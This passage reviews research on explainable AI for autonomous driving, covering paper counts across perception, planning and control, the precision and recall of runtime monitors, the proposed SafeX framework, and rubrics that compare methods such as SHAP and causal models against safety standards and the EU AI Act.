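Clustering can produce more specific findings when it keeps the original signals. *Conditional Latent Block Model* (2020) groups 20 signals from 56 simulations of a car whose control logic returns it to the middle of the lane when it drifts. It put position signals in one group, control signals in another, and constant or steadily increasing signals in a third. In one group of simulations, the car returned to the middle of its lane and then repeatedly bounced back at the same road markings. An engineer can replay those simulations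 to look for the cause. The paper studies control logic in general, so it isn't evidence about neural controllers.

### Trees, formulas and optimization

The methods for explaining planners also apply to controllers with a few meaningful inputs. Bastani's team, for example, extracted a decision tree for a simulated running robot. But a controller's output varies continuously, while an ordinary decision tree gives one fixed value per leaf. To cover accelerations from −6 to 2 m/s² with an error of at most 0.1, a tree needs at least 40 leaves, and the car may jerk slightly whenever the tree switches between them. A short formula avoids both the large number of leaves and the jerks.

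The Stanley controller, named after the car that won the desert race, is such a formula:

steering angle = ψ + arctan(ke/v)

where ψ is the difference between the car's heading and the direction of the path, e is its distance from the path, v is its speed and k is a constant. Suppose the heading is off by 0.02 radians, the car is 0.3 metres from the path at 10 metres per second, and k is 1. The angle is about 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.05 radians, so the distance from the path accounts for three fifths of the steering. Because the formula is a sum of two terms, an engineer can read these importance scores directly from it.

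MPC takes more work to explain because its output comes from an optimization, but its objectives and limits are explicit. An engineer can find the effect of one limit by removing it and solving the problem again. If the car brakes at 1 m/s² with the two-second rule and would have braked at 0.4 m/s² without it, the rule accounts for the extra 0.6 m/s². Unlike with the safety filter, the remaining 0.4 m/s² can also be explained, because it follows from the written objectives.

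### Why the literature is small

Kuznietsov and colleagues describe control as consistently neglected, despite intensive research on safe reinforcement learning for neural controllers. One possible reason is that classical controllers, such as the Stanley formula, hardly need explaining. Even a neural controller with two inputs is easy to examine, because running it on 100 values of each takes only 10,000 runs and shows nearly all of its behaviour. This argument weakens as the number of inputs grows, since the same grid would need a trillion runs for six inputs.

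The size of the control category also depends on how researchers divide the driving task. Moving the five end-to-end papers on steering, braking or control into this category would enlarge it without adding any studies of how a controller follows a path.

The review's search probably missed some relevant work. It was run in September 2023 and required the title, abstract or keywords to contain a word beginning with "expla" or "interp", or the abbreviation "XAI", along with a word beginning with "safe" or "trust". The abstract by Li and colleagues mentions interpretability, explainability, driving and control, but not safety or trust, so the search would have missed the paper unless its keywords included a word beginning with "safe" or "trust".

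Papers on barrier functions are likely to fail the other requirement. *Beyond Safety Filtering* (2026), on reinforcement learning with barrier functions for connected vehicles, cites work on merging from slip roads and on avoiding collisions with car-like robots. These papers' titles mention barriers and learning but not explanation. Zheng and colleagues use the same kind of mathematics, but their paper was eligible for the review because they present it as a contribution to explainability. If projecting an action onto a safe set counts as an explanation, other barrier-function filters belong in the control category too, whether or not their developers describe them as explanations.

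## Which categories have the most and least work

Kuznietsov and colleagues list only two papers on control. How small that number is depends on how they searched and how many papers they list for the other driving tasks.

### From 273 papers to 84

Kuznietsov and colleagues searched the academic databases Scopus, Web of Science and IEEE Xplore between 22 and 26 September 2023. They looked for methods that explain driving software and, separately, for general frameworks that build explanations into it. A paper's title, abstract or keywords had to mention explanation, self-driving, and either safety or trust. A paper on methods also needed a word for a driving task, such as "object detection", "prediction" or "control". After removing duplicates, they had 256 papers on methods and 17 on frameworks.

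They filtered these 273 papers first by title, abstract and keywords, then by full text, which left 84. They kept papers that were motivated at least partly by safety or trust and proposed something concrete, such as an algorithm. They dropped papers that made no attempt at explanation, were mainly about something other than self-driving, or did not address perception, prediction, planning or control.

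Anyone can repeat the search because the search terms are published. The filtering is harder to repeat, since two people may disagree about what motivated a paper. Kuznietsov and colleagues criticize *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) for describing its search in too little detail to repeat.

### Papers by task and mode

The review lists methods in four tables but gives no totals by task and mode. The table below totals the entries, counting each paper once and keeping the labels Kuznietsov and colleagues assigned.

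| Task | Importance | Inherent | Surrogate | Example | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perception | 12 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 22 |
| Planning and prediction | 19 | 11 | 6 | 0 | 36 |
| Control | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| End-to-end | 16 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| All tasks | 47 | 25 | 8 | 0 | 80 |

The total is 80 rather than 84 mainly because the review doesn't tabulate its five papers on safety validation. Adding those gives 85, one more than the review's count. The difference may come from a subtraction error. In one version of the review's flowchart, two filters remove 142 and then 46 of the 273 papers, which leaves 85, but the last box shows 84. The match could be a coincidence, because the search also found three framework papers, two of which are in none of the tables. A difference of one paper doesn't affect any of the comparisons below.

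Some of the zeros could be due to chance, such as the one for end-to-end surrogates. If task and mode were unrelated, a table with the same totals would have two end-to-end surrogates on average and none about 9% of the time. The shortage of control papers is much clearer, because there are only two across all modes.

Sorting the same papers by what the readable part is for gives a different picture of end-to-end models.

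| Task | Interpretable design | Surrogate | Monitoring | Auxiliary explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perception | 7 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Planning and prediction | 14 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Control | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| End-to-end | 0 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| All tasks | 22 | 10 | 13 | 35 |

Of the 20 end-to-end papers, 18 offer only auxiliary explanations, which are by-products of the model's operation. These 18 include all four end-to-end papers with the mode "inherent". The models in those four papers output an overhead map or a forecast of the scene, but the networks that produce these outputs are as opaque as any other. The review found no end-to-end model that is interpretable by design.

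Planning and prediction has the most even spread of uses. It also has 13 of the 14 papers on symbolic models, probably because its inputs, such as distances and speeds, already have a meaning. But its 36 papers are not all independent. Stefano Albrecht, one of the review's authors, co-wrote seven of them, including IGP2, GRIT and CEMA. His papers account for five of the 11 inherent methods and two of the six surrogates. A keyword search would find papers with "interpretable" or "explanations" and "autonomous" in their titles whoever wrote them, so this is no sign of unfair selection. Still, the evidence for readable planners comes largely from one group's designs.

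### The fullest category and its evaluation

Importance methods that explain single cases account for about 40 of the 80 papers, and most of them produce heat maps or attention weights. They are the best example of how a category can have many papers without anyone having checked whether its explanations are right or whether they help the people they are meant for.

The evaluation column in the tables lists only the dataset or simulator each method ran on, such as KITTI or CARLA, so it doesn't show whether the researchers tested the faithfulness of the explanations. In the text, Kuznietsov and colleagues call the evaluation of auxiliary methods "usually cursory", with numbers that are hard to interpret and no qualitative insight.

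Several of their descriptions support that judgement. Yu and colleagues added attention to a model that predicts risk, but they give one example of what the attention explains and no measurements. Wei and colleagues claim that their attention mask makes a planner safer and easier to interpret, because people can inspect which laser data it uses, but they don't evaluate either benefit. Li and colleagues' version of SHAP for lane changes gives scores that people can rationalize as sensible driving, but nobody has shown that the scores improve people's understanding.

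There are exceptions. Schinagl's team deleted laser points in order of importance to see whether detections got worse. Nowak and colleagues used heat maps to find spurious predictions by a network that detects charging points for buses, then trained it on additional images chosen with the maps' help. Kuznietsov and colleagues report that this made the network more robust. Most papers in the category don't show that their maps are useful, as this result does, though a useful map may not be faithful in every case.

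Outside tests give more reason for concern about attention. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026) deleted objects from the input of the planner PlanT and found that, in scenes with two relevant objects, attention missed about half of them. This result from one planner may not hold for every attention model in the review, but few of those models have been tested in a comparable way.

Smaller categories can have stronger evidence. GRIT and OGRIT are only two papers, but they use a solver to prove statements about what their trees predict, and they report the statements that turned out to be false. None of the heat maps in the review has this kind of evidence.

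### Tests with people

According to the tables, 7 of the 80 papers report a user study. Six of these concern planning and prediction, and the other is Zemni's work on end-to-end models. The share of papers that report a user study differs greatly by mode.

| Mode | Papers | With a user study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Importance | 47 | 3 |
| Inherent | 25 | 1 |
| Surrogate | 8 | 3 |

Among the modes with any papers, surrogates have the fewest, with eight, but the largest share tested with people. This is partly because three teams set out to explain planners to an audience and measured whether they had succeeded. With so few papers, one more or fewer would change the proportion considerably.

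The true number of user studies is at least eight. The captions say that no paper on monitoring or auxiliary explanations included one, yet the text describes a human evaluation in a paper by Zhang and colleagues from the auxiliary table. In that evaluation, people found explanations based on objects more persuasive than explanations based on pixels. The entry seems to cite the wrong paper, because the reference is to a study of how explaining lane changes affects drivers. That study also involved people, so the caption is wrong whichever paper was meant. (Another entry, for decision trees by Omeiza's team, cites that team's survey of the field.)

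The quality of the studies also varies. Kuznietsov and colleagues describe a 2022 method by Omeiza's team for generating a driving commentary as the only interpretable design with a thorough study of how explanations affect users. Omeiza's team also asked what people needed in terms of intelligibility, accountability and trust. However, the method needs a specialized dataset with detailed annotations, which other developers may not have.

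No perception paper in the tables reports a user study. An experiment could measure whether engineers find a detector's fault faster with its heat map than without it. This would also test whether imperfect heat maps give engineers useful leads. There would be no point in testing the maps on passengers, who may never see them.

### Gaps that the review names

Kuznietsov and colleagues say control is more neglected than perception and planning. They also find little work on sensors other than cameras, although most leading perception systems use LiDAR for accurate distances. Schinagl's method is the only one for perception they explicitly describe as working on LiDAR data. They call for explanations that cover several sensors together.

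Safety validation is a third gap, and it may be larger than the review's five papers suggest. Only two of them fit the category's definition, one by Corso and Kochenderfer and one by DeCastro and colleagues. DeCastro's method describes in logical formulas how a simulated driver's settings affect its behaviour, so a tester can use the formulas to produce the behaviour a test needs. Of the other three papers, Li and colleagues' classifies dangerous vehicles, Kang and colleagues' predicts collisions and extracts accident scenarios from attention maps, and Shao and colleagues' presents a driving network that outputs intermediate features, which a controller uses to drive more safely. Li's and Shao's papers could have gone under auxiliary explanations, leaving perhaps two or three papers on validation.

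The lack of user studies is part of a wider separation that Kuznietsov and colleagues observe between research on what people need from explanations and research on explaining driving software. Their review somewhat exaggerates this separation because they did not search for work on conversations with users. They also note that generative models, which can produce text or images, hardly appear in the review, although the search did not exclude them.

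### How much the counts depend on the method

The requirement that a paper mention safety or trust probably has the largest effect. It selects papers by what their abstracts mention rather than whether their methods could be used in safety work. Kim and Canny's 2017 study of attention in steering networks is missing from the review, although its title contains "interpretable" and "self-driving cars". *Causal Agents*, the 2022 test that deleted irrelevant road users from recorded traffic, is also missing, but its title has no word for explanation. Both papers tested whether a network responds to things it should ignore. The search may have missed some of the better evaluations, which would make the field look weaker than it was.

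The search terms for driving tasks had less effect on the number of control papers, because "control" is common in this literature and the search accepted any word beginning with it. They may have reduced the number of end-to-end papers, because the search had no term for end-to-end driving and found these papers only if they mentioned perception, planning or another listed task.

Relabelling papers can also fill some empty cells. Six papers in the surrogate table have the mode "importance". Counting them as surrogates would raise the surrogate mode from 8 papers to 14 and lower importance from 47 to 41. End-to-end models would then have two surrogates instead of none, including Zemni's scene generator. If that generator counted as an example method instead, the mode "example" would have its first paper. Under any of these changes, importance would still be the largest mode and control would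 still have two papers.

### Whether SHAP is the most common method

Priyadershi and colleagues, whose 2026 paper matches explanation methods to safety standards, write that SHAP is the most frequent method in the 84 papers. SHAP appears in only three rows of the review's tables: Ponn's work on detectors, a study of vehicle following by Cui and colleagues, and Li's modified version for lane changes. The text links Grad-CAM to seven papers and attention to at least a dozen.

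Only one of the four tables has a column that names the technique, so some papers may use SHAP without the review mentioning it. For example, the review doesn't specify the method that Fang and colleagues' monitor uses to calculate how much each input contributed to a sensor anomaly. But SHAP would need at least five unmentioned uses to overtake Grad-CAM, and about ten to overtake attention.

The review may have caused the misunderstanding. According to its summary of surrogates, SHAP is common in planning and prediction, and only three works did not rely on it. In the table, four of the six works did not. The count is four rather than three because one lane-change study used a different score called mean impact value.

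Elsewhere, Priyadershi and colleagues name SHAP, Grad-CAM and attention together as the dominant methods, which fits the tables much better. They acknowledge that they inferred the distribution from the categories in two surveys, the other being by Atakishiyev and colleagues, and did not count exactly. Their objection to SHAP, that it produces a ranked list where a standard requires a chain of causes, doesn't depend on how many papers use it.

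### Work since September 2023

Kuznietsov and colleagues published the review in October 2024, more than a year after their literature search, so it doesn't cover work from the year before publication.

Some gaps have since narrowed. Liu and colleagues (2024) and You and colleagues (2026) developed importance maps for LiDAR detectors. Park and colleagues (2025) attributed shares of a fusion network's output to its sensors, and Cao and colleagues (2026) examined when the camera or the LiDAR misses an object. D'BEAST, which explains decisions by past mistakes in training, belongs under "example". Vision-language-action models have made generative methods prominent, and researchers have published a small number of tests of the models' reasoning traces, many with unfavourable results.

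Other new papers add to categories that already had many papers. For example, the 2026 attention network by Hosseini Azad and colleagues is another local importance method for end-to-end driving. Its evaluation compares the network's explanations with human labels instead of testing what caused the network's actions.

Research on users has also continued. *A Transparency Paradox?* (2024) studies how the level of detail in an explanation affects passengers when the car's perception makes mistakes. The level of detail matters because a detailed explanation can reveal errors that a vague one would hide. In *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze (2025) review the field from a human factors perspective and propose research that considers user needs, regulation and ethics as well as technology. Such work addresses the separation that Kuznietsov and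 colleagues described, but tests of whether heat maps and attention weights are faithful are still missing.

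## What the explanations can support in safety work

A heat map could be useful in a moving car even if nobody has tested its faithfulness, provided it looks different when the network is about to make a mistake. A runtime monitor, which checks another program's output during the drive, relies on such signals to raise an alarm when something seems wrong. The car can then hand control to the driver or, if it has no driver, slow down and stop somewhere safe.

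### Comparing heat maps on the road

*Insufficiency-Driven DNN Error Detection in the Context of SOTIF* (Hacker and Seewig, 2023) presents the traffic-sign monitor mentioned earlier, which compares each sign's occlusion heat map with a stored one. Kuznietsov and colleagues report that the monitor measures the difference as a Euclidean distance.

For example, a stop sign divided into quarters might have stored importance scores of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. A new stop sign with scores of 0.35, 0.45, 0.1 and 0.1 has a distance of √(0.05² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.07 from the stored scores. If a sticker on the last quarter changes the scores to 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, the distance is about 0.73. With a threshold of 0.3, only the sign with the sticker raises an alarm.

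A developer can test this alarm without knowing whether the maps are faithful, by counting how many wrong and how many correct classifications exceed the threshold. An accident investigator does need a faithful map, because it has to identify what caused the error. The alarm will miss errors in which the network relied on the usual part of the image. For example, a network that classifies a dirty 30 sign as an 80 has probably relied on the first digit, as it would for any speed limit.

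Occlusion is also slow, because covering a sign at 100 positions takes 100 extra runs of the network. Kuznietsov and colleagues call the computation required a huge challenge for monitors, which must work quickly without taking resources from the main system.

### Checking a detector against named parts

Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Model-Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors*, check each detection with a second, smaller network. This monitor looks for false detections, which can make a car brake needlessly and be hit from behind. It cuts the detected box out of the image and converts it to a colourless edge image. A concept bottleneck model then classifies the object by parts such as a head, a leg, a wheel or a licence plate. If the detector reported a person but the concept model does not classify the object as one, the monitor raises an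 alarm.

A monitor has to keep working in conditions where the detector makes mistakes. In artificial fog, an ordinary concept model's accuracy on people fell from 89.3% to 34.6%. With the edge filter, accuracy fell only from 87.4% to 84.7%.

Keser and colleagues tested the monitor on two detectors, YOLOv5 with everyday photographs from the COCO dataset and SqueezeDet with road scenes from KITTI. In the table, precision is the share of alarms that flagged a real error, and recall is the share of errors that triggered an alarm. The ranges cover two ways of counting errors.

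| Errors the monitor should find | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-existent people, COCO | 20–23% | 4% |
| Non-existent cars, COCO | 26–35% | 12% |
| False pedestrian boxes, KITTI | 83% | 1% |
| The same, after retraining the monitor | 72% | 95% |
| False car boxes, KITTI | 96% | 7% |
| The same, after retraining the monitor | 81% | 56% |

The COCO results may understate the monitor's ability. Keser and colleagues inspected more than 50 of the errors the monitor had supposedly missed and found that most involved real objects with missing or inaccurate labels.

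Retraining made the monitor far more useful on KITTI but weakened two of the reasons for building it. Keser and colleagues wanted a monitor that would not need adapting whenever the detector changed, yet they retrained this one on SqueezeDet's own mistakes. The new training labels also recorded only whether each box was false, so the units for heads and legs may no longer correspond closely to those body parts. The paper's accuracies of over 90% for these units come from the version before retraining.

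It is harder to decide what the car should do after an alarm. The monitor's precision for pedestrians is 72%, so 28 of every 100 alarms about them concern a correct box. If the car deleted the box after every alarm, it would ignore a real person in those 28 cases. It would be safer to pass a lower confidence to the planner or check another sensor. The monitor also can't help with a pedestrian the detector missed, because there is no box to check.

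### SafeX

No single monitor covers the whole driving task, so Kuznietsov and colleagues propose combining several in a framework called SafeX. A central program receives the results of a safety check on each module's output and uses information from the modules to answer passengers' questions.

They outline two versions. In the first, every module is a neural network. Heat maps help explain perception, a random forest like Ponn's predicts detection errors, and Keser's concept model checks pedestrian detections. CEMA explains the planner's decisions, Schmidt's decision tree verifies them, and clustering is applied to the controller's signals. In the second version, the modules are themselves readable. Perception uses Losch's concept layer, planning uses IGP2's tree search, and control uses Zheng's safety filter. A readable module could also take over when a monitor rejects a neural network's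 output.

SafeX is a concept that Kuznietsov and colleagues did not build or test, and its parts are not yet compatible. Losch's network labels pixels, but IGP2 needs the position and speed of each vehicle. CEMA's simulations use an IGP2-style planner, so CEMA could misdescribe a neural planner that decides differently. The first version of SafeX also has no check on the controller, because the clustering only summarizes recorded signals.

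Kuznietsov and colleagues compare layered monitoring to slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice covers the holes in the others. The layers protect less when the monitors fail at the same times. If two monitors each miss 100 of 1,000 faults and their failures are unrelated, about 10 faults escape both. If both depend on the same camera and fail in the same fog, up to 100 escape. Adding monitors also adds false alarms. Five unrelated monitors that each give a false alarm in 1% of situations would together interrupt the car in about 5%.

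### What the safety standards ask for

Before a car goes on sale, its developer has to assemble an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is safe enough. Several standards describe what that evidence should cover. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a broken camera cable. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a detector missing a red light in low sun. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies to AI in road vehicles and was still in development when Kuznietsov and colleagues wrote their review. AMLAS is guidance from the University of York on safety arguments for machine learning.

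Priyadershi and colleagues, in *Output Type Before Quality*, ask which explanation methods could supply the evidence these four documents require. They start from a passage in ISO/PAS 8800 that describes a chain of events in which a triggering condition activates a fault or weakness in the AI, the AI makes an error, and the error spreads through the system. For the missed light, low sun might wash out the lamp, so that the AI fails to detect it and the car drives through the junction. SHAP would instead return a ranked list of features, perhaps with "brightness" near the top. Even an accurate list would not show how one event led to the next.

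### Three levels of causal question

The theoretical basis for their comparison is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions. An example uses the imaginary driving network that brakes for either the light or the van, and 100 recorded approaches to a junction, 50 of them with a red light. The van ahead slows in 40 of the red-light recordings and in 10 of the others.

Association, the lowest level, is about what occurs together. The car brakes in all 50 recordings with a red light and in 10 of the 50 without one, a difference of 80 percentage points.

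Intervention means changing a cause and observing what happens. Suppose an engineer edits the light in all 100 recordings and leaves the van as it was. The car brakes in all 100 recordings when every light is red, and in only the 50 where the van slows when every light is green. The light's effect is 50 percentage points. The other 30 points of the difference in the unedited recordings came from the van's tendency to slow at red lights.

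A counterfactual question is about one event that has already happened. Suppose the car braked at a red light behind a slowing van, and we want to know whether it would have braked if the light had been green. It would still have braked because of the van. The light therefore made no difference to this stop, even though it affects the network's braking by 50 points on average.

Pearl writes the first two quantities as P(brake | red) and P(brake | do(red)). Data on the first are not always enough to determine the second. Priyadershi and colleagues argue that methods that measure only association therefore can't answer questions from the higher levels, however well an engineer implements the methods. They include SHAP, Grad-CAM and reasoning traces in this group.

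### Nineteen criteria and six methods

Priyadershi and colleagues turned the documents' requirements into 19 criteria for seven stages of a car's development and use. Four are for identifying hazards, two for defining safety requirements, three for managing data, one for developing the model, two for verifying it, three for monitoring it on the road and four for investigating incidents. The hazard criteria are a directed chain of causes, the size of each effect, control for confounding (such as the van's share of the 80 points) and a list of triggering conditions. One incident criterion is that the explanation separates the root cause from its symptoms.

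They then asked whether each method's type of output could in principle meet each criterion. The most successful method was the structural causal model, a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects, with an equation for how each variable depends on its causes. They also included causal tracing, the other method they class as causal.

| Method | Satisfies | Partly satisfies | Fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
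| Structural causal model | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactual explanation | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Reasoning trace | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 3 | 14 |

Within a stage, each method gets 2 points for each criterion it satisfies, 1 for each it partly satisfies and 0 for each it fails. The gap between causal and other methods is the best causal method's score minus the best other method's score, divided by the maximum possible score. Hazard identification has four criteria, so the maximum is 8 points. The structural causal model scores 8 and the best other method, counterfactual explanation, scores 3, which gives a gap of (8 − 3)/8 = 62.5%.

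Priyadershi and colleagues consider causal methods necessary at any stage where the gap between the best causal and non-causal methods is at least 30%. Incident investigation and data management also qualify, with gaps of 50% each. The best causal and non-causal methods tie at three of the remaining stages, including runtime monitoring, where structural causal models and reasoning traces both score 4 out of 6. At model development, reasoning traces score higher than the best causal method.

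These scores cover only the type of output, so a causal graph with every arrow in the wrong place would still meet the criterion for a directed chain. Priyadershi and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the right type of output as necessary but not sufficient.

### A causal model that missed the fog

Their pilot shows how much the right type and the right answer can differ. They used one vision-language-action model and 1,996 recorded driving clips. They made 39 versions of each clip by adding brightening, darkening, random noise, fog, motion blur, rain or a blocked sensor at several strengths. They then applied three of the six methods to the results.

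A program learned the structural causal model's graph from the data by testing which variables depend on each other. In ten runs with different splits of the clips, it always linked brightening, darkening and noise to errors in the planned path, but never fog, motion blur, rain or the blocked sensor. Simply comparing the planned paths from clean and disturbed images showed an effect for all seven disturbances.

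The program used a strict statistical threshold of 0.01. At the more usual 0.05 it also found fog, but it missed the other three even at 0.10. Priyadershi and colleagues attribute the misses to the test, which performed poorly with small effects and with columns that were at least 92% zeros. A better test might find the missing links, but an investigator using the fitted graph would have wrongly ruled out rain as a cause.

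The program was no better at diagnosis. It correctly inferred which disturbance had caused a failure from later effects 30.4% of the time, while always guessing the most common answer would have been right 30.8% of the time. It therefore could not locate faults, even though structural causal models meet the rubric's criterion for doing so.

SHAP did only moderately well. Priyadershi and colleagues applied it to a model that predicted the size of the path error, but that model explained only about 12% of the variation, so the SHAP scores describe a poor predictor. Among failures that left the reasoning trace unchanged, SHAP placed the actual disturbance in its top five features in 52.9% of cases. In one such failure, the car was slowly approaching a stop signal in a brightened image. SHAP ranked brightness eighth, the causal model's learned diagnosis identified a symptom instead of the cause,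 and the trace showed no sign of a problem.

More generally, changes in the reasoning trace were not a reliable warning of large path errors. Among the quarter of disturbed images where these errors were largest, the trace changed in only 48.4%.

All three methods produced the type of output the rubric predicted, but this is weak support for the rubric because SHAP, for example, returns a ranking by definition, whatever the data. Priyadershi and colleagues therefore call the match a sanity check and not a validation.

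### What counts as causal

The rubric's results depend heavily on what "cause" means in the standards. Priyadershi and colleagues take a demand for causal evidence to require answers at Pearl's second or third level. A safety engineer might instead understand it as a well-reasoned account of how a failure could happen, which an expert can write without fitting a causal model. Priyadershi and colleagues acknowledge that other readings would favour causal methods less, but they support their own by reporting that ISO/PAS 8800 lists causal Bayesian networks and counterfactual analysis among its techniques. However, listing a technique doesn't make it a requirement, and they inferred two of the four hazard criteria, effect size and control for confounding, from clauses that do not state them directly.

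Changing any single score by one step in either direction left all three stages above the 30% threshold. This test doesn't cover the main uncertainty, which is how to interpret "causal", because a different interpretation would change several scores at once.

Their division into causal and correlational methods is also questionable. They call the plain comparison correlational, but they added the fog to the same clips themselves and changed nothing else. That is an intervention in Pearl's sense, and it gives cleaner causal evidence than a graph inferred from the pooled data. The comparison measures the size of the fog's effect on path error, which is one of the criteria, but it doesn't reveal the steps between them, so it can't supply the whole chain. SHAP is similar, because the common version that samples each feature independently also changes the model's inputs and records the resulting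 outputs. Its scores describe the effects of changing those inputs, but not of changing the traffic that produced them.

Priyadershi and colleagues also filled in all 114 cells of the rubric themselves. They propose that two or three outside raters repeat the scoring without seeing the original scores, and they promise to downgrade any result the raters dispute. Priyadershi and colleagues all work for NVIDIA, whose driving models produce reasoning traces, but they scored those traces as failing seven criteria.

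Despite these doubts, the objection to using SHAP as evidence of a causal chain still holds, because a ranked list doesn't show which factors cause which. The case for fitting a structural causal model is weaker, because when engineers can disturb the input themselves, a controlled comparison is simpler and, in this pilot, found more. Priyadershi and colleagues partly concede this, accepting that correlational methods can screen for possible triggers as long as the assurance case doesn't use them as its main causal evidence.

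### A legal ranking with SHAP on top

European law leads to a different ranking. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) compared ten methods with three sets of duties that the EU's AI Act imposes for high-risk systems. Providers must document how a system works and give its users enough information to interpret and oversee it. People affected by certain decisions are entitled to a "clear and meaningful" explanation.

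A legal expert on the team translated each duty into properties such as faithfulness, stability and brevity, and the team scored every method on them from 1 to 5. For the explanation owed to an affected person, SHAP scores 5 for faithfulness, 4 for robustness and 3 for brevity, which gives an average of 0.80 after dividing by 5. LIME averages 0.40. SHAP also scores highest for the other two duties, with 0.84 for information to users and 0.76 for documentation.

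SHAP can lead this legal ranking and still fail nine of the 19 safety criteria because the two comparisons measure different things. Sovrano and colleagues assess whether an explanation represents the model accurately and consistently, while the safety rubric tests whether it contains a chain from a road condition to a hazard. The ranking can't show whether a structural causal model would do better, or how Grad-CAM and attention compare, because its ten methods include none of these.

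The scores are open to dispute. ChatGPT drafted them, Sovrano and colleagues revised every one, and they describe the results as indicators, not proof of compliance. They gave SHAP 4 out of 5 for resistance to manipulation, whereas Kuznietsov and colleagues list Shapley values among the methods prone to manipulation. SHAP's full marks for faithfulness also assume exact Shapley values, which are rarely practical to compute for a model with many inputs.

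The paper doesn't discuss vehicles, so a carmaker can't assume that these duties apply to driving software. The right to an explanation, for example, covers a list of uses that includes credit scoring. For driving, Kuznietsov and colleagues judge that heat maps, attention maps and Shapley values help build explanations but are not sufficient where regulators or courts have to rely on them, because the scores are inconsistent and may be wrong.
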